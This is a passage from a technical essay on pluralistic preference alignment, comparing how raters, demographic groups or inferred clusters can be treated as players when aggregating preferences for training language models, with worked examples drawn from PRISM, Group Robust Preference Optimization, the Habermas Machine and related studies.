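Here βᵥ is the agent's temperature, the strength of its KL penalty, and πᵥ is its influence. Influence is the share of time a random walk would spend at the agent if the walk moved from each agent to the others in proportion to the attention that agent gives them. An agent has high influence if it gets attention from agents with high influence.

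With these weights, agents whose responses have to beat a fixed opponent converge on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. If the opponent is instead an average of current policies, the network's collective policy, averaged over the rounds, is a maximal lottery of the weighted kernel, up to an error that Vojnović bounds.

The formula does not include the number of raters behind each model. Suppose one model represents the 60 raters who prefer A and another the 40 who prefer B. If the models give each other equal attention and have the same temperature, their weights are equal, as in the two-cluster row of the first table. To reproduce the population shares, the first model could give 20 per cent of its attention to the second and receive 30 per cent in return, which makes their influence 0.6 and 0.4. Temperatures of 0.10 and 0.15 with equal attention would give the same weights.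 If separate models for the 25 and the 15 replace the second model, with attention and temperatures equal, the kernel's entry for A falls to 0.33. An engineer who sets a temperature to stabilise training may not realise that it also determines the weight of a group of raters.

Vojnović illustrates the weighted sum with three language models, each aligned to a different attribute in a dataset of human ratings. The models reached the response that the formula identifies both when a model's weight came from its temperature and when the same weight came from the attention it received. This supports the claim that temperature and attention are interchangeable, although each model represented an attribute of responses rather than a group of people.

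If each agent instead keeps a fixed reference of its own, the agents generally end up with different policies, and the network does not determine any weights. Vojnović shows that any weighted mean of these policies is approximately a maximal lottery for the kernel with the same weights. Whoever combines the policies into one model therefore decides how much each party counts, as in the heterogeneous game of Wu and colleagues.

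A model that never updates can dominate the others even though it has no weight in this sense. In Vojnović's example, two agents mildly prefer y₁ and give 20 per cent of their attention to a frozen model that strongly prefers y₀. Each agent multiplies its own preference by five, the reciprocal of 0.2, but still gives y₀ a probability of 0.71 and y₁ only 0.26. Because the frozen model influences the other two but they don't influence it, the random walk no longer defines a weight for every agent. The raters behind the two learning models get a policy that favours the response they like less.

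## Every rater as a player

Treating every rater as a player prevents the shifts in weight that regrouping caused in the example of the 100 raters. But the welfare and bargaining rules then need a utility for each rater, so the developer has to estimate a separate preference model for each one from the few judgements they supplied.

### How much one rater reveals

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a public dataset that links every judgement to a pseudonymous rater. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, each filled in a survey and then talked to language models about topics of their choice. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-scoring model then gave two responses at each later turn, and the participant scored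 these in the same way.

The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, or about 5 conversations and 46 scores per person. An opening turn yields at most six pairs and a later turn yields one, which gives about 45 comparisons per person. These carry less information than would be expected from 45 comparisons, because the six pairs built from four scores overlap, and the two responses in a later turn come from the same model and tend to be similar. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two raters have rarely compared the same pair, and the developer has to predict how each rater would have judged most pairs.

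Raters are also inconsistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to four models, then rated and ranked them. The ratings and the ranking agreed on the favourite in only 68.8 per cent of trials.

Noise of this size matters much more when each rater is a party than when comparisons are pooled into one kernel. Suppose 100 raters all prefer A to B, but each picks A only 70 per cent of the time. After five comparisons each, about 16 of them will have picked B more often. Pooling the 500 comparisons still gives a win rate close to 0.70, with a standard error of 0.02. But because some raters appear to prefer B, max-min over individuals gives A a probability of 0.50, when the correct answer is 1. To have a 95 per cent chance that none of the 100 appears to prefer B, the developer needs just over 60 comparisons on this one question from every rater.

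### Borrowing from other raters

Practical methods therefore use other people's data to fill in each person's preferences. One approach is to learn a common representation and give each rater a few personal parameters. The method in PRISM-X, called P-DPO, gives rater i an embedding

eᵢ = V · wᵢ,

where V is a bank of components that all raters share and wᵢ is a set of personal weights. The language model reads the embedding as ten artificial tokens in front of the prompt. Training also includes a generic user, whose embedding captures what raters have in common and serves anyone without data.

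Kirk and colleagues tested the personal parameters on the people whose data produced them. About two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. On first responses, they chose the personalised model 31.8 per cent of the time, a model trained on everyone's pooled data 28.5 per cent, the original model 22.0 per cent, and a model with a written description of the user in its prompt 17.7 per cent. The personalised model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale.

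So most of the benefit came from pooled data. The raters may still differ in ways that 45 comparisons are too few to detect. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model can also adapt to people indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions. But the result suggests a risk in feeding 1,500 personal reward models into a bargaining formula, because small differences between noisy estimates could decide the outcome.

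Simulated raters are not yet a good substitute for individual people. Given a participant's profile and conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite model 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Across all participants, its rankings closely matched the human ones, so it was useful for estimating an average. A newer model might predict individual preferences better.

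Another approach trains a model to infer a new person's reward from a few comparisons in its input, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple transformer can't infer everyone's reward correctly from binary choices, even with unlimited data. The transformer averages the choices and applies one fixed linear map to the result, but that average is not a linear function of preference strength.

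Suppose, for example, that there is a single feature and that a rater's true reward difference between two responses is θ. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the average of the rater's choices approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a rater with θ = 1 and 0.96 for a second rater with θ = 4. A linear map that is correct for the first rater multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates the second rater's θ as 2.1. The model then predicts that the second rater will choose the better response 89 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 98 per cent.

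Sun and colleagues propose recording response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Their theory and experiments support this. They also claim that binary choices make adaptation impossible even for expressive transformers, but their proof covers only a single layer with linear attention. In the example, a non-linear map would recover θ exactly.

### What the guarantees require

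How much does sharing help? *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, which Zhong and colleagues first circulated in March 2024 and later revised, gives an answer for datasets that record which party made each comparison. A party can be one person or a group with several annotators. Its reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, plus a constant, and party m's weights are

θₘ = U αₘ.

All parties share the matrix U, which reduces the d features to r dimensions. The r numbers in αₘ describe how much party m cares about each dimension. The method fits U and all the αₘ together by maximum likelihood, under a Bradley-Terry model for each party.

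With M parties and n comparisons from each, the error in any party's reward is, with probability 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, at most

√[(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n].

The first term is the error from estimating a party's own r numbers. The second is the error from learning U, which the parties share. The third grows slowly with the number of parties because the bound has to hold for all of them at once. Take d = 1,000, r = 3 and δ = 0.05. With the same n for each party, going from 10 parties to 1,500 makes the bound about ten times smaller, but going from 1,500 to 100,000 reduces it by only a little over a third. After that, the developer needs more comparisons per person to reduce the error, and four times as many to halve it. The loss in welfare follows the same formula, multiplied by a coefficient for how well the data cover the responses the best policy would give.

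The theorem doesn't cover a dataset like PRISM if each individual is a party. It requires the number of comparisons per party, n, to be much larger than the number of features, d. A language model usually has thousands of features, while PRISM has about 45 comparisons per person. If parties supply different amounts of data, n is the smallest amount, so the guarantee for everyone depends on the least active rater. In the paper's simulation, joint estimation beat both separate models and a pooled model, but the simulation used 24 parties, 24 features and at least 150 comparisons per party.

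After estimating the rewards, the method scores each candidate policy using the least favourable rewards still plausible given the data, then picks the policy with the highest score. This pessimism guards against choosing a response because its reward was overestimated by chance. Under the max-min rule, however, a rater can look worst off only because there is little data on that rater.

The Nash version also needs a constant C₀ that makes every reward positive. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they can't determine C₀, but its value can change which response is chosen. Suppose response X is worth 0 to one party and 5 to the other, while Y is worth 2 to both. With C₀ = 1, the product of the two parties' shifted rewards is 6 for X and 9 for Y, so Y wins. With C₀ = 10, it is 150 for X and 144 for Y, so X wins. Adding C₀ to every reward is the same as lowering everyone's fallback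 by C₀. This part of the analysis also covers only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a prompt.

For preferences that no reward can represent, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* uses the von Neumann winner, another name for a maximal lottery. The method computes each party's margin for one response over another, as wins minus losses divided by comparisons, and averages the margins with equal weights. Before solving the game, it subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each entry:

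√[2 log(4MSA²/δ) / n₀].

Here S is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses, and n₀ is the smallest number of times that any party compared the pair, or 1 if some party never compared it.

This penalty makes the partition matter even when the average kernel stays the same. Suppose 100 raters each compare two responses once and 60 choose the first, a margin of 0.2. If each rater is a separate party and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 4.6 and the policy chooses the first response 52 per cent of the time. If the same raters form one party, the penalty falls to 0.34 and the policy chooses the first response 79 per cent of the time. A maximal lottery without the penalty would always choose it. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of M and shrinks as 1/√n. In this example, it guarantees nothing until each party has supplied about 27,500 comparisons, although worst-case bounds like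 this are usually loose.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine makes up for the shortage of comparisons by having people write down their opinions. It predicts each group member's preferences separately and uses the predictions to choose a text for the group, not to train a policy. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

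Each member privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements for the group. A second, the personalised reward model, reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that member would rank the candidates. The system then runs a simulated election in which every member has one vote. Members rank the leading statements themselves and critique the winner, and the system uses their critiques to draft and select revised statements. The voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but it still gives each of several near-identical voters a full vote.

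In 75 groups, one participant acted as a mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, but members endorsed them more strongly even after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. According to a follow-up essay by Tessler and others, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. This is evidence that predicting preferences person by person can be useful when each person supplies a written argument as well as clicks.

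Tessler and colleagues measured the influence of minorities by placing opinions and statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement, based on their wording. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. One vote per person therefore produced roughly proportional influence, and the extra weight came after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts objections from the minority. Ordinary preference training has no equivalent round of critique and revision.

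The extra weight didn't stop opinions from moving towards the majority. Majorities grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and minorities in 20 to 26 per cent. Outside judges also found no clear difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view. The weights are averages across groups, so they don't show how a lone dissenter fared.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and got similar levels of endorsement and a similar rise in agreement. Much of the later discussion has been about the design. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences over statements instead of asking for them directly. These predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle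 to express their views, as the follow-up essay acknowledges, so the system may cast their votes wrongly more often, even though each vote counts equally.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a different concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. The philosopher Volpe, whose argument appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Both objections cast doubt on treating endorsement as proof of fair representation, though neither disputes the measured preferences.

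The follow-up essay also proposes handling 1,000 people by finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then within clusters of tables, then among the clusters. Individuals would be parties only at their own table, and the parties above that level would be groups. The composition of each table could affect the result, as it does in an indirect election.

### One rater against a hundred

Suppose 60 raters value only response A, 40 value only B, and one values only D. Each rater's utility is the probability of getting their preferred response. In the table, every rater counts as a party. The NLHF results assume a uniform reference policy and raters who choose at random between two responses they don't value.

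| Rule | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| NLHF, β = 0.1 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Nash bargaining, zero fallback | 59.4% | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| Max-min | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Max-min gives the lone dissenter's preferred response the same probability as the one preferred by the 60 raters, because the worst-off rater's utility is the smallest of the three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. Nash bargaining maximises a⁶⁰ · b⁴⁰ · d, where a, b and d are the three probabilities, so each response's probability equals the fraction of the 101 raters who prefer it. In NLHF, D keeps 4 per cent mainly because the reference policy gave it a third, and its share drops to about 0.2 per cent at β = 0.05.

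Max-min gave each of the other 100 raters their preferred response half the time before the dissenter joined, and a third of the time afterwards. If ten dissenters each wanted a different response, max-min would give each of the twelve responses a twelfth of the time, so the dissenters' share would total about 83 per cent. Under Nash bargaining it would total about 9 per cent. A careless rater whose answers suggest a preference for D affects max-min as much as a sincere one does, and someone who understands the rule has a reason to pose as a dissenter.

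Nash bargaining gives a more sensible result in this case, but only because the fallback is zero. If the fallback were a uniform reference policy, it would give D a third too, just as it split A and B evenly for the 100 raters.

### Equal standing among those recruited

The best argument for treating each rater as a player is that it requires no categories. Nobody has to decide whether a rater counts as young, religious or British, and a person who disagrees with others of the same background is still represented separately. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked PRISM's models essentially the same question still differed in their preferences.

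The equality holds only among the raters the developer recruited. PRISM recruited 300 people each from the UK and the US to make samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Those two countries supply 40 per cent of the raters but have about 5 per cent of the world's population. With one vote per rater, the recruitment quotas act as weights. A developer who wants to correct this has to weight raters by country, which brings back the categories that treating each rater as a player was supposed to avoid.

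Raters' attention is a bigger obstacle than money. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 per person and 23p per score. At that rate, participants' pay for the whole dataset comes to just under £16,000. But each person completed only about 18 turns, on about five topics of their own choosing. Getting 60 comparisons on one disputed question from every rater would take far more of their time, and a deployed model faces many disputed questions.

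Recruiting more people helps in a different way. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues drew samples of 10 to 100 people, let each sample choose its favourite of 21 models, and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model with lower average welfare. A sample of 100 white Americans seemed to pick a model that suited the US population as a whole better than the one a representative 100 picked, but it left non-white people worse off.

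## Demographic groups as players

A developer can make each demographic group a player, with its own term in the training objective, to protect groups that a sample of raters might underrepresent.

Treating demographic groups as players requires a group label for every comparison, which usually comes from a survey of the raters. Training calculates a separate loss for each group, which is high when the model fits that group's comparisons badly, and a rule combines the losses. If the rule weights each loss by the group's share of the data, the grouping has no effect, as with averaged kernels. The grouping matters under other rules, such as using only the highest group loss.

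### The worst-group objective

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method of this kind in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Its initials, GRPO, now usually refer to Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm in which a "group" is a set of responses the model generated for one prompt.

Group Robust Preference Optimization builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. For a comparison in which a rater chose y over y', let

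h = log(π(y)/ref(y)) − log(π(y')/ref(y')).

The quantity h measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The quantity σ(βh) is the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the rater's choice. Before training, h is zero, so the probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69.

A group's loss L_g is its average loss over its comparisons, and the objective is to choose the policy that minimises the largest L_g. Ramesh and colleagues rewrite this as a zero-sum game between the policy and an opponent that distributes weight among the groups. The policy minimises the weighted loss and the opponent maximises it. Even here, the groups only determine the payoffs and are not players in the strict sense.

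Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison at random and multiplies the weight of that rater's group by an exponential of the loss. It divides the loss by the group's share of the data so that a large group doesn't gain weight merely because the algorithm draws from it more often. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model by an amount proportional to the group's new weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the group with the higher loss has a weight of 0.55 after one round and 0.88 after ten, if neither loss changes.

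Ramesh and colleagues also write the group's name into the prompt, which may matter more than the worst-group rule. The model can then give one answer on behalf of Nigerians and another on behalf of Japanese people, so their preferences no longer conflict. For each group, the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is that group's reward. Ramesh and colleagues prove that this holds with or without the worst-group rule, so the rule mainly matters when the model has too little capacity or data to fit every group well. In contrast, the max-min rule for a single shared policy has to trade one group off against another. Naming the group also means that, once the model is in use, either users have to declare their group or the developer has to guess it.

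In simulations with two artificial groups, the method usually had a lower worst-group error than ordinary training. When the groups differed only in size, giving more weight to the smaller group's comparisons did nearly as well. In some simulations, a version with a squared loss overfitted and made larger errors than its ordinary counterpart.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used Google's Gemma-2B model and treated Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan as the groups, with between 309 and 712 questions each. Over five runs, the squared-loss version lowered the worst group's loss compared with ordinary training. It also brought the five groups' losses closer together and raised the lowest group accuracy, which is how often the model could tell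 a country's preferred answer from another answer. They report these gains in charts without exact figures. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 31 questions for China, so small gains could be noise.

Two countries gained weight during training, and the model already did badly on both before preference training began. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain its poor result.

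The experiment also removed disagreement inside each country. The training data always treated a country's most popular answer as the winner and a random alternative as the loser. A country that splits 40, 35 and 25 per cent between three answers looks the same in this data as a country with one opinion. The method balanced the most popular answers from five countries, and people who chose other answers had no influence on the result.

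Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to fit. Focusing on the worst group can also lower average performance, so they offer a compromise:

(1 − χ) · (sum of μ_g · L_g over all groups) + χ · (the largest L_g).

Here χ sets how much the worst group matters. The weights μ_g bring back the choice between population shares and equal weights.

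### Groups that models choose among

*LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game whose players are language-model agents that run competing social media accounts. Each agent chooses which demographic groups to imitate. Wang and colleagues train a separate model on each group's answers, and an agent's strategy is a set of weights over these models. For example, an agent might answer like one group 70 per cent of the time and like another 30 per cent.

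Agents gain from imitating large groups, because a group's size represents the attention it can give. They lose from mixing groups that contradict each other and from resembling other agents. An agent's payoff does not depend on how satisfied any group is.

Wang and colleagues use the term political exclusion for equilibria in which every agent gives some group no weight. Suppose there are two agents and two groups, with 80 and 20 per cent of the population. With only two groups, the penalty for contradiction is the same for every mixture, so it doesn't affect the agents' choices. If attention counts twice as much as being different, each agent does best by imitating only the larger group, whatever the other agent does, and the smaller group gets no weight. If attention and being different count equally, there is an equilibrium in which both agents give the smaller group a weight of 20 per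 cent. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms could prevent exclusion by changing the incentives.

Treating a demographic group as a player means that the group enters training as if it had one set of preferences. This assumes that people who share a demographic label typically have similar preferences.

### How far disagreement follows group lines

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing raters' groups helps to predict their judgements. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans, about 22 each, on whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a shared language model with a separate final layer for each rater. They then added a layer for each gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation.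 As a control, they repeated the experiment after randomly shuffling raters between groups.

The real groups did no better than random ones. On macro F1, an accuracy score out of 100, the model scored 62.2 for women without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the baseline had already learned from each rater's own judgements, so the experiment shows only that demographics add little when those judgements are available.

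In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested the model on raters absent from its training data, to find out what demographics add without a personal record. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of texts, or the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict each rating. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an ID number for the rater.

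Demographics helped a little for raters whose other judgements were in the training data, but the ID number helped much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. Demographics were almost useless for new raters. The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, so their attributes worked like an ID number. There was no consistent gain for common combinations.

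These experiments test whether a particular model can learn a pattern, and the model may have missed a real one. The safety dataset, for example, has only 104 raters, too few to learn how most combinations of four attributes relate to ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting 2023 result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did.

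That safety dataset comes from DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study differences between groups (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Orlikowski and colleagues used the part in which 123 American raters judged the same 350 conversations, where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Removing careless raters left 104. Because every rater judged every conversation, differences between the groups can't be due to their having seen different material.

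Aroyo and colleagues compared how much raters agreed within each racial group. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement, but white raters were the most likely to concentrate on a single answer. A developer looking for groups with a shared view could therefore pick different groups depending on the measure.

Even so, a demographic grouping that explains very little disagreement can still matter to training, because the policy can depend heavily on which group the developer trains on. Suppose two groups of equal size have 52.5 and 47.5 per cent support for response A. Group membership then accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variance in people's choices, so it is nearly useless for predicting an individual's choice. Yet NLHF with a uniform reference and β = 0.01 gives A a probability of 0.92 if the developer trains on the first group alone and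 0.08 if the developer trains on the second alone. Even groups X and Y from the earlier example, with 71 and 33 per cent support for A, account for only 13 per cent of the variance.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

A more direct test is to train models on ratings from different groups and compare the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) does this. Its 1,095 raters, from the United States and Germany, each scored five responses to prompts about gender-related subjects, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Raters of the same response disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

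Some of this disagreement was between demographic groups. Ali and colleagues tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected ratings of each of the five qualities, and found significant effects in 7 of the 20 combinations. Only gender had a significant effect on toxicity ratings, with men rating the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black raters rated the responses 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white raters did, and conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are not differences in average score.

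Members of the same group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Across the political and ethnic groups, it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black raters.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They did this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the outputs. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Ali and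 colleagues describe these gaps as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. All three were statistically significant, but training on ratings of one quality did not produce a significant difference in the other.

The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect on toxicity. The next table shows how much each method lowered the toxicity score compared with a model without this training.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
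|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The gap between training on every rating and training on a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Using every rating supplies more training examples, but that can't explain most of the gap, because averaging leaves only one rating per response and still does much better than a majority vote. As with the earlier result about voting inside a party, how a developer combines the preferences of a group's members can matter more than the choice of group.

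Conservative and Black raters gave the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings unexpectedly scored lower. One plausible explanation is that generous ratings change the model less during training. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to the judgements of liberal and white raters. Its scores matched human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time, but that doesn't show which model conservative or Black users would prefer. The experiment shows that group data can modestly change a model's behaviour, but not that each group gets a model it likes better.

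### When a group has no single preference

A worst-group rule can stall training if one group is internally split. Suppose 90 per cent of one group prefer response A to response B, while another group splits evenly. The split group's DPO loss starts at 0.69, and no policy can lower it. The other group's loss also starts at 0.69 but could fall to 0.33. Because the objective depends only on the largest loss, the untrained model is already optimal.

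Writing the group's name into the prompt doesn't help, because the split group still has the largest loss. Few groups split evenly on every prompt in real training, but a group with more internal disagreement still has a higher minimum loss, so it gets a larger adaptive weight even when the model already fits it as well as possible. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this problem by using only each country's most popular answer, which hides disagreement within the country.

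Max-min with utilities doesn't have this fault. In the same example, the split group's average utility is 0.5 under every policy, so the rule allows the model to choose A every time. Utility measures how much a group's members like the answers, whereas loss measures how badly the model predicts their choices, so the group with the highest loss may be the most divided rather than the worst off.

A group's average rating can also differ from every member's rating. If half the members rate a response 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3. A group whose members all chose 3 would have the same average, although its members would probably react very differently to the trained model.

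A worst-group rule doesn't protect a minority spread evenly across the groups. If 15 per cent of people in every country use screen readers and prefer answers without tables, max-min between countries always produces tables unless the developer makes those users a separate group. Countries, age bands and ethnic groups are useful players when conflicts follow those lines, but the low agreement within the groups that Ali and colleagues studied suggests that much of the conflict over toxicity doesn't follow them.

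### Intersections and small cells

Combining attributes might produce groups whose members have more in common. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) suggest that single attributes may be too coarse, referring to intersectionality, the idea that a combination of attributes can produce experiences that no single attribute explains. The experience of being a man, for instance, may differ with education.

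Groups shrink quickly as more attributes are used to define them. DICES aimed to have ten raters in each of twelve cells, formed by crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. Dividing those 120 people by two genders as well would leave five per cell, and adding four levels of education would leave about one. The players would then be individual raters again, with the same shortage of data for each person. It would also be hard to tell whether a cell's ratings reflect a shared experience or one person's taste, as happened with unusual combinations of attributes in *Beyond Demographics*.

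Small cells distort the result of a worst-group rule for the same reason that noisy individual raters do. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in each of twelve demographic cells prefer A, and the developer samples nine people from each. Each sample has a 27 per cent chance of containing a majority for B, and there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the twelve does. Max-min will therefore nearly always give A a probability of 0.50, when the correct answer for these groups is 1. Statistical models that pull the estimates for small cells towards the overall average would reduce this error, but they also make an unusual group look more typical than it is.

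The 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues had 23 non-binary raters out of 5,002. The model's score for them had a standard deviation of 6 to 7.5 points across runs, compared with about 1 point or less for men and women. If everyone supplied the same number of comparisons, Group Robust Preference Optimization would multiply the loss of each comparison from a group of that size by about 217, so a few careless answers could have a large effect on training. In the method's convergence guarantee, which covers only a simplified class of policies, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy also grows in proportion to that multiplier.

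Decisions about data quality also have more influence in small groups. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for careless work, including 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The exclusions may all have been correct, but they changed who represented the affected groups.

### The case for public labels

A group can have a claim to representation even if its members disagree. A parliament that reserves seats for a minority doesn't first check whether its members all vote the same way. On this view, the experiments on predicting ratings test the wrong thing, because the demographic labels are meant to make the process fair to people whom developers have often ignored.

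Demographic labels have practical advantages for that purpose. They are public, so people can see how many raters a developer recruited from their group. People can also challenge the labels without knowing anything about machine learning. A non-binary person, for example, can object that the raters in DICES fall into only two genders. Because a label stays the same from one prompt to the next, outsiders can compare how a model treats the same group across subjects and versions.

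Demographic labels also reflect histories of exclusion. Aroyo and colleagues use demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. They cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from raters in neither group. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to be more useful when the texts concern the groups themselves. A label that predicts little across ordinary comments could still help predict ratings of comments that insult the people it describes.

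Ali and colleagues cite Lazar and Nelson's argument that AI safety comes from a demographic monoculture and therefore lacks legitimacy. They recommend regular audits of which groups dominate the data and how technical choices suppress minority views. This is a good reason to collect demographic labels even where they have little predictive value.

But the legitimacy argument doesn't establish how much weight a group should have or why its average should represent its members. The developer still chooses the categories, sometimes for convenience. Aroyo and colleagues limited the number of groups partly to make recruitment and analysis easier. Stability is also a drawback, since nationality may matter for a question about a national holiday but not for how a model formats code.

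The argument therefore supports recruiting people from excluded groups and checking how the model treats them more strongly than it supports making each group a player. The individual members have the claim to be heard, and averaging their preferences can silence some of them. Auditors can count how many members of each group dislike the model's answers without assuming that they all want the same thing.

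## Inferring preference clusters and using them as players

A developer who doesn't want to rely on demographic labels can use an algorithm to group raters with similar judgements. The algorithm needs the usual table of comparisons, plus a pseudonymous identifier for each rater. To form the clusters, it either measures how similar the raters' judgements are or fits a statistical model in which each rater belongs to one of a few hidden types. The developer then trains a reward model or a policy for each cluster and applies a rule, such as max-min, to get a single policy. Some methods omit that last step and produce one policy per cluster.

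### How expectation-maximisation finds clusters

The usual statistical model is a mixture of preference models. It assumes K clusters, where cluster k contains a fraction ηₖ of the raters and has its own reward function rₖ. A member of cluster k chooses y over y' with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(rₖ(y) − rₖ(y')). Fitting this model is circular, because the developer needs the rewards to assign raters to clusters and needs those assignments to fit the rewards.

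Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm from 1977, starts with a guess and alternates between the two tasks. For rater i, let Lᵢₖ be the product of the probabilities that cluster k's reward gives to the choices the rater made. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that rater i belongs to cluster k:

γᵢₖ = ηₖLᵢₖ / (sum of ηⱼLᵢⱼ over all clusters j).

The maximisation step sets ηₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over all raters and refits each rₖ to everyone's comparisons, weighting rater i's by γᵢₖ. The algorithm repeats the expectation and maximisation steps until the estimates stop changing. A bad starting guess can lead it to a poor solution.

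Suppose cluster 1 has 80 per cent of the raters, cluster 2 has 20 per cent, and a rater makes three comparisons.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first choice | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the second choice | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the third choice | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product of the three | 0.140 | 0.336 |
| Product × cluster's share | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| Probability that the rater belongs | 0.625 | 0.375 |

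The three choices fit cluster 2 more than twice as well as cluster 1, but cluster 1 is four times as large, so the rater is more likely to belong to cluster 1. Under soft assignment, the algorithm weights the rater's comparisons by 0.625 when it refits cluster 1's reward and by 0.375 when it refits cluster 2's.

Hard assignment puts the whole rater in one cluster. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a hard rule that compares only the products and ignores the clusters' shares, so it would put this rater in cluster 2. Uncertain raters therefore tend to join the larger cluster under soft assignment, but not under this rule.

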